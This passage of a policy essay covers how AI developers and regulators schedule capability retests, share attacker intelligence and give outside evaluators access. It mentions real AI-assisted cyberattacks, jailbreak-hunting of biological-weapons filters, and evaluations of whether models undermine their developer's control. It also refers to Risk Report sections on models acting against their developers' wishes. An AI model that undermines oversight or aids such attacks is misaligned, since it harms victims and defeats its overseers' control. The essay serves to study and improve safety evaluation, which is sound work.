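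Both sides have a good case about novices, and repeating Active Site's trial with current models would help settle the disagreement. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of participants with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. If 25% did, compared with 5% of those with only the internet, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7%.

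Repeating a trial of undergraduates would not resolve the argument about how much a model would help experts. A scientist like the one the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters already has the training and the laboratory, so results from undergraduates are very weak evidence. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents could let skilled users try out far more designs than before. Trials of that kind of help are harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

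## Rules on when a model must be tested again

Active Site's trial took almost eight months from its first session to a published result, and four frontier models came out while it was running. Any retesting rule has to allow for such delays. It can require a new test when time has passed, when the model has changed, or when outside conditions have changed, such as a new attack method, a better scaffold or cheaper computing.

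A calendar rule, such as a test every six months, requires retesting even if no one has noticed a change. The retests will eventually cover new attack methods and changed targets, provided that evaluators update the test before each run. Running the same tasks with the same scaffold on the same model will produce the same score, apart from random variation.

A rule that requires retesting when the model changes catches new abilities quickly and shows when a test has become saturated. But it misses cases where people learn to get better results from an unchanged model, as Google's Project Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo.

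A rule that requires retesting after changes in the world directly addresses the problem of tests that simulate an outdated attacker. But someone has to watch for those changes and decide which are big enough to matter. A developer that doesn't look for new attack methods will never find a reason to retest.

### How far models move between tests

If time horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a gap of L months. The table uses AISI's November 2025 and February 2026 estimates of the doubling time in hacking (8 months and 4.7 months), and the rough figure of 2.9 months for tests with a much larger token budget.

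| Gap between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4.2 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 18 times |

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the three-year gap that EU banks can leave between tests would mean growth of about 200 times.

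These figures describe the best models available at each date. A developer that tests every new model before release will catch some of this growth, but the figures still matter for anything it doesn't redo each time, such as its threat model or choice of tasks.

A developer can also use the formula to work out how much margin it needs. Suppose it considers a model dangerous once it can do attack tasks that take an expert eight hours, and its current model can do four-hour tasks. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a successor could reach the threshold before the next six-monthly test. For successors to stay below the threshold until that test, the current model's time horizon would have to be no more than about 3.3 hours.

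The calculation assumes smooth progress, but the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview showed that abilities can jump. A time horizon also doesn't measure harm. Going from two-hour tasks to five-hour tasks may hardly help an attacker who only lacks a password, but could be decisive for one who needs an exploit that takes an expert five hours to write. More frequent tests don't help if they all assume that attackers still use last year's methods.

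### Anthropic's rule in 2025

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic has rewritten its rule on retesting more than once and published some of its reasons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment when either of two conditions was met, one of which was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. A model meets this condition when it performs as well as the last fully assessed model would have if trained with four times the computing power.

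The other condition for retesting was six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure how much these improvements added. The rule covered existing models as well as new ones, so an unchanged model could become due for a retest. This was the closest the policy came to a trigger based on the outside world, though it covered new ways of using a model and not new ways of attacking a victim.

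Each full assessment had to include a "compelling case" that Anthropic had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, and that none of those left untested carried substantial risk. Evaluators had to assume that attackers might jailbreak or steal the model, and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to forecast how much scores might rise before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish each assessment within about a month.

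Anthropic's retesting interval was three months until October 2024. That month, it admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It said the three-month interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

The arithmetic partly supports this decision. If models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 1.6-fold between tests three months apart and 2.4-fold between tests six months apart. Weak elicitation can hide a much larger difference, since AISI's larger token budget raised the best models' time horizon about sevenfold. A careful test every six months can therefore be more informative than a rushed one every three, if the developer uses the extra time to improve the test.

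### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped both conditions. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps that schedule.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
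|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly more capable or riskier model |
| What it requires | A full assessment, with tests | A report or analysis of the risks |
| Threat models | Argue that no important one is missing | Describe them and the criteria for choosing them |
| Elicitation | Consider what a realistic attacker could use | No standard |
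| If Anthropic can't show that risk is low | Add safeguards or restrict the model | Explain whether the benefits justify the risk |

The biggest change is that the schedule now applies to a report instead of a test. The report has to include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy sets no limit on how old those results can be. Anthropic could meet the deadline with last year's results for an old model, even if better scaffolds had since become available. Its teams may still follow the old elicitation standard, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy what standard to expect.

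Version 3.4 also lets a report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic says makes thorough reports easier to produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. If the next report takes the full six months, readers will by then be relying on a seven-month-old description. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems like "quite a while".

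A report can also be on time and still rest on thin evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of the February report, in which Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of junior researchers. Running the relevant tests more often would not have helped, because models had saturated most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

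The old compute condition had an advantage over a fixed calendar because it required retesting sooner when progress sped up. Version 3.4 illustrates an ordinary year of progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and a fourfold increase would take about 3.8 months.

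*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this claim on what it expects from future models, and had said a day earlier that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. If the doubling time in hacking also halved, to 2.35 months, a six-month gap would allow as much growth as a year does now.

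Faster progress would still lead to more analyses under version 3.4. Anthropic must publish one whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the requirement covers only chemical and biological weapons, automated research and the danger that a model pursues goals of its own.

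Cyberattacks are missing from that list. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic had listed them as a capability that needed continuing investigation and hoped for updates about every six months. It removed the reference in version 3.0 without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer think cyberattacks are likely to be catastrophic, while Mowshowitz finds the omission odd and thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking abilities, but the retesting rule in its main safety policy doesn't cover cyberattacks, even though they are the field with the best evidence about attackers.

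### Should a retest be able to stop a release?

Under the old policy, a bad result could force Anthropic to add safeguards, withdraw a model or pause training. Anthropic now argues that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Williams and Freund report another reason. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could be very expensive, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The same incentive could lead a developer to test late or with little effort. Removing the penalty for declaring may make its reports more honest.

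Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many people had relied on the old commitments in important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, recalls Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Williams and Freund worry that the company is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that it sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They are still fairly positive overall, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

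Anthropic has since held back models without a binding rule. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This weakens the claim that only a firm commitment would make Anthropic pause. But the company can end a voluntary pause at any time, and its chief executive still opposes stopping development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, which would take some of these decisions away from individual companies.

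The incentive argument is a good reason to separate testing from automatic penalties, but it isn't a reason for the policy to include less about elicitation or missing threat models. Anthropic could have dropped the pause and kept both of those requirements.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and companies can comply in other ways if they can show that those work. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

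The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says developers will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. It also says that when developers elicit a model's abilities, they should match the efforts of likely misusers. A developer that kept using a 2025 scaffold would therefore fall behind the standard as scaffolds improved, even if nobody amended the text.

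The code combines all three kinds of trigger. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers must choose when to run quick evaluations and justify those choices. They can base the timing on dates, training compute, stages of development, who has access, the computing power available when the model runs, or the tools it can use. The last two could prompt an evaluation when computing gets cheaper or scaffolds improve.

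The developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model. It must repeat the assessment if the model's use changes substantially, or if the conditions that made the risk acceptable will soon no longer be met. It must also update its report to regulators as risks change, and review its whole framework at least once a year.

Suppose a developer accepts a model's risks in February partly because no free scaffold lets it carry out a complete attack on a small company network. In April, someone posts one that does. Under the EU code, the developer would have to repeat the assessment. Anthropic's policy would not require anything until the next Risk Report, because the model itself hasn't changed.

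The rule works only if the developer writes down its assumptions specifically enough that later events could prove them false. A developer that writes "No free scaffold completes this range for less than $1,000" knows what to watch for and when to retest. "The model cannot carry out a serious attack" is too vague for this purpose.

The code also requires developers to keep monitoring their models after release. They can collect reports from users, run bug bounties, and monitor code repositories and social media, where new scaffolds often appear first. They should also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available to them.

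The Act's rules for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the overview, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering recalls. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's law, SB 53, relies more on a fixed schedule. Williams and Freund note that it requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish test results for individual models. Outsiders can learn from those results what each new model can do, but not whether a new attack method has led the company to retest an older one.

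### Does anyone have to update the attacker?

The EU code comes closest to requiring developers to update their assumptions about attackers when they retest a model. A full assessment starts with identifying risks and building scenarios, so a developer that has to repeat it must also reconsider its threat model. The developer must draw on incident reports and on evidence from outside the company. But the code leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the developer, so a company could repeat the process and assume much the same attacker as before.

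Anthropic's 2025 policy explicitly required the company to revise its threat models for safeguards by continually updating its account of how people might misuse a released model. For protection against model theft, the policy suggested using ATT&CK and required a plan for revising the threat model over time. For capability tests, it instead required the company, each time a full assessment was due, to make a new case that nothing important was missing.

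Version 3.4 requires each Risk Report to set out the threat models, but not to argue that the list is complete. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does argue that its threat modelling is sufficient, but in a section about models that act against their developer's wishes, not people who misuse them. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the company adjusts how it identifies and assesses risks as it learns more about how people use its models, but gives no deadline for doing so.

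Anthropic changed a threat model in May 2026 without attributing the change to anything attackers had done. In February, its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons referred to significant help for groups such as expert teams with moderate resources. Since May, it has asked whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so a rising baseline doesn't hide a series of small increases. It said the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about.

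Public cases in which new attacker behaviour changed a particular capability test are hard to find. Google's threat reports don't identify one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says the company used what it learned from misuse to strengthen its safeguards. AISI's evaluation of unauthorised supply-chain attacks was a response to the models it was testing, not to human attackers.

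Safeguard testing has moved faster than capability testing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for jailbreaks in the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system with bug bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and in October declared that it had met its goal of matching or beating the outside participants. A similar system for capability tests could keep trying new scaffolds and attack plans on deployed models, so that a retest would not have to wait for a scheduled date or a new release.

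## How information about attackers reaches evaluators

A rule that requires a retest when attackers change their methods works only if evaluators hear about the change. Different groups hold different parts of the evidence. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital and steal patient records. The model's developer has the criminal's prompts and the commands the model wrote, but may not know whether the commands worked. The security firm that investigates for the hospital can trace the intruder's path through the network, but may not know that a model helped. An intelligence agency may know who the criminal works for. To turn this attack into a test, an evaluator needs at least the developer's and the security firm's evidence, and often has neither.

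Developers have been more willing to give outside evaluators access to models than evidence about attackers. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered hacking and planning laboratory work. The outside teams apply their own methods, so they also have to work out for themselves what attackers are like.

### Public reports and statistics

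Anyone can read a developer's threat reports, and the developer needs little legal protection to publish them if it leaves out the names of victims and customers. But the reports can take months to appear. Anthropic disclosed the Claude Code spying campaign about two months after detecting it, and Google took five months to describe the program that used Gemini to rewrite itself. The reports also leave out much of what a test designer would need to copy an attack, such as the full prompts, the attacker's scaffold and the attempts that failed.

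Guru and colleagues at Anthropic also gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of misuse for its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study of security breaches. Anthropic often can't see whether an attack succeeded, but Verizon's breach records could show this. The two companies would still have to match individual attackers with individual breaches to learn which kinds of AI help lead to successful break-ins, and they can't do that with totals.

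In June 2026 Anthropic was also talking to MITRE about ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues want new categories that span the existing tactics, for agents that chain techniques or choose targets by themselves. Shared labels would let evaluators in different organisations compare results.

Anthropic also shares technical indicators, attackers' methods and the findings of its investigations with partners in government and industry "on an ongoing basis". This is probably faster than publishing, but outsiders can't tell how much of this information reaches anyone who designs capability tests.

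### Private channels between companies

Computer security has better systems for sharing information about attackers. STIX is a standard, software-readable format for describing threats, and TAXII is a protocol for sending those descriptions. A bank that spots a malicious internet address can send it to other banks' security systems within minutes. Many industries also have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, whose members exchange warnings and label each one to show how widely others may share it. The financial industry set one up in 1999.

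Defenders can block a malicious address, but evaluators learn almost nothing from it about the attacker's method. The STIX format can describe methods as well as addresses, and MITRE publishes ATT&CK in it. Developers could use STIX to send evaluators an outline of an AI-assisted attack, with the order of the steps, the tools the agent used and the points where a person stepped in.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including under competition law, when they share signs of cyber threats in approved ways. Congress let the Act lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily. Congress wrote it with malicious code and network traffic in mind, so a developer's lawyers might hesitate to share a long chat transcript. The Act also covers only cyber threats, so a developer that catches someone asking for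 help with a pathogen can't rely on it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. One developer could warn the others about a jailbreak before attackers try it on their models. The agreement covers member companies, so an independent evaluator such as METR learns of a warning only if a member passes it on. Rival companies can set confidentiality rules by contract, but they remain subject to competition law, so their lawyers have a reason to keep the exchanges narrow.

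### Classified intelligence

Government evaluators are better placed to use secret evidence. AISI is part of a British government department and works with the country's security agencies. In November 2024 its American counterpart, now called CAISI, set up a taskforce on testing models for national security risks, with members from several departments, including Defense and Energy.

An agency can sometimes share the useful part of a secret without revealing the rest. The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology has become dangerous, written at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could access. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, which it described publicly in August 2025. An agency could take the same approach with capability tests by telling evaluators which step of an attack a particular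 group usually fails at, without saying how it knows.

Outsiders then have to take the test's realism on trust. This matters most in biology, where classified intelligence may be the best evidence available.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Claude Code campaign probably would not have qualified, even though evaluators learned a lot from it about AI-assisted attacks.

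The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These rules probably cover more misuse than California's, because a breach doesn't have to cause mass casualties or enormous losses to be reportable. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators of important services that suffer a significant incident must also send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month.

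None of these rules gives outside evaluators a right to see the reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, although the state can share them with other parts of government and must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The EU's confidentiality rules also restrict who can see what developers submit. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which might give a few evaluators access to the reports.

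### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows evaluators more than it publishes, and they publish their conclusions and what evidence they can.

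Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. The journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike those inspectors, METR has no legal powers and depends on an agreement with the company it examines.

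METR's first big study looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR published its findings a week after the work ended, much faster than most of the channels above.

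Readers could check little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. The work started in August, so it may have run under older terms. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

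The access still let METR disagree with Anthropic on an important point. METR read a private version of the company's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" too. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Two of the four evaluators have described their terms in some detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of Apollo's conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

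| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company can have redacted | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
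| Other limits on publishing | Must not reveal what was redacted | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

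Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Its six-week pilot starts in early December, and its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR plans to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and then to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

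Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and it expects to deepen the relationships.

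### Can embedded evaluators see misuse records?

All four of OpenAI's agreements concern the behaviour of its models, so evaluators would not learn from them how people have recently misused those models. Transluce's access covers models, test transcripts, internal evaluations and safety documents. METR will get monitoring records from one training run.

The programmes' focus follows from the events that led to them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose earlier in development. Evaluators therefore want to see training and internal use. Evidence of misuse mostly builds up after release, so evaluators would need a different kind of access to study it.

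METR's position at Anthropic comes closer, since its remit includes incidents and it uses much the same tools as the company's risk assessors. But Anthropic can redact customer data, so METR might be able to read about an attack without being able to describe it. Accenture's work is another possibility. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red teaming and tests of safeguards as part of that work, and both would benefit from records of real attackers. Anthropic acknowledges there that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see.

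An evaluator with access to several developers could learn things that no single developer can see. METR has already done something similar for a different risk. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. If METR or another evaluator had similar access to data on banned accounts, it could compare them across developers and might spot attackers who split their work between companies, as the intruders at the Mexican water utility did. It could then publish the sequence of steps and leave out the prompts and the victims.

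### Publishing tests or keeping them private

Publishing a test lets other researchers find its mistakes and run it on new models. It can also show attackers what works, and future models may train on the answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a 100-task test, and the answers to 20 tasks leak into its training data. It gets those 20 right and solves 40% of the other 80, for a score of 52%. A developer that restricts models scoring above 50% would then restrict this one only because of the leaked answers.

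The size of the effect varies. In 2024 the data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school maths problems to match a well-known public set, and kept them private. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but many of the strongest models did about as well on both sets. The effect may be larger on hacking tests, because people post full solutions to capture-the-flag tasks, and a model can solve a task just by having memorised its flag.

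Private tests reduce this problem, which is why DeepMind took its 50 hacking challenges from a private library. But evaluators who run private tasks on a developer's servers still show the developer the tasks, unless it agrees not to keep them. A developer may also already have access to an unpublished test. FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems from Epoch AI, was unpublished, but OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced a record score, but kept a separate set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

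Secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out flaws in a test, such as a simulated attacker that is three years out of date. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader version of this argument about the risk of losing control of AI. The field has no settled methods for measuring that risk, and she thinks it can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect. The argument applies equally to an attacker model based on secret misuse records.

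Computer security researchers have used staged disclosure as a compromise for years. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, and then gives users another 30 to install the fix, before it publishes the details. Gambit delayed disclosure of the Mexican government breach by six weeks for the same reason. Evaluators could similarly publish each set of test tasks when they replace it, so that others can check the old results. Staged disclosure works less well for dangers that nobody can patch. Instructions for growing a virus are no safer after 90 days, and a jailbreak for an open-weight model will keep working on every copy that people have already downloaded.

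The remaining option is to share sensitive tests and records with a small vetted group. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers evaluating a model can read its output. Staff also avoid denying that they have access to something, because a few denials would let a listener work out what they do have access to.

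Each organisation added to the group gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March. It says attackers also probed its systems in May and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near misses. An evaluator that held several companies' misuse records and a private set of attack tasks would be worth much more effort for a state to attack.

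The best level of disclosure probably differs between parts of a test. Evaluators can usually publish who the imagined attacker is, how recent the evidence is, how much they spent on each attempt and how many attempts they made. This lets outsiders notice when the imagined attacker is out of date, without helping real attackers. Evaluators can keep the tasks and answers private until they retire them, and have a few vetted reviewers check them in the meantime. Some biology tasks should never be published, so the choice of reviewers matters more in biology than in cyber.
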